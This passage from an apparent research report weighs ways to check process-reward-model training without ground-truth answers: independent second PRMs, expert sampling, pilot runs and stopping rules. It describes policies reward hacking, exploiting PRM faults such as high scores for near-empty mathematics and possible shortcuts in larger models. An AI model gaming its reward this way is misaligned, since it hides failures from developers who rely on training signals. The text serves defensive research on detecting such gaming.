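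A second PRM that is not used in training is more useful. In the VeriGate experiments, Math-Shepherd gave very low scores to solutions that the Qwen PRM overrated, without access to the answers. But two PRMs can share a fault. The Qwen PRM and a PRM trained on human labels both gave high scores to text with almost no mathematics. *Reward Under Attack* suggests combining PRMs with different weaknesses, which will help only to the extent that the weaknesses differ. A developer who adds the second PRM to the reward can no longer use it as an independent check.

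Human judgement is the most direct replacement. If experts judge 400 randomly chosen solutions at each checkpoint, they can estimate the share that are sound to within about five percentage points. Ten checkpoints would take 4,000 judgements, which is feasible for short mathematical solutions but expensive for long tasks in medicine or biology. The experts would also have to agree on what counts as sound, and the ProcessBench experts often could not agree even for mathematics.

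A developer can also test the method in a field where answers exist, by training the PRM and the policy without the answers and then using them to measure the results. The experiments with ScalePRM's final verdict and with uPRM did essentially this. Success would show that the method can work, but applying that result to a field without answers requires the resemblance premise again, this time between fields.

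### The case against waiting

The checks take a lot of expert time or computation. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge a chain, labelling 300 chains takes 50 hours and labelling 30,000 takes 5,000. Automatic labelling replaces expert time with computation. To label 64,000 solutions for one PRM, Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write about a million verifications. Pilot runs add more computation. Five pilots of 100 updates each (three repeats, one run with an answer check and one with a random reward) use half as much as the 1,000-update run they are meant to protect.

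Imperfect rewards can also be useful, and a developer who demands near-perfect scores before any training would give up their benefits. The policy that Cheng and colleagues trained on the lowest step score learned quickly before its run failed, and they could still use the saved checkpoint. When accuracy is easy to measure and a failed run costs little, a developer may learn more by starting early and watching the run closely than by testing for another month.

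Results from a pilot on a small policy may also not hold for a larger one. In the VeriGate experiments, a developer who ran the pilot on the 1.5-billion-parameter policy would have rejected a reward that did little harm to the 7-billion-parameter one. Accepting a reward that harms the larger policy is at least as worrying, because a more capable policy may find shortcuts that a small one can't. The published runs compare policies of up to about 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about which mistake is more likely at larger scales.

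These objections are reasons to make the pilot the first part of the intended run, with the same policy, PRM and reward formula, and to apply the stopping rule from the first update. If accuracy rises, training continues and little computation is wasted. If it falls, the developer returns to a saved checkpoint. But this works only if someone can measure accuracy during training. Reward rises in both hacked and successful runs, so it can't be used to tell them apart, however long training continues.
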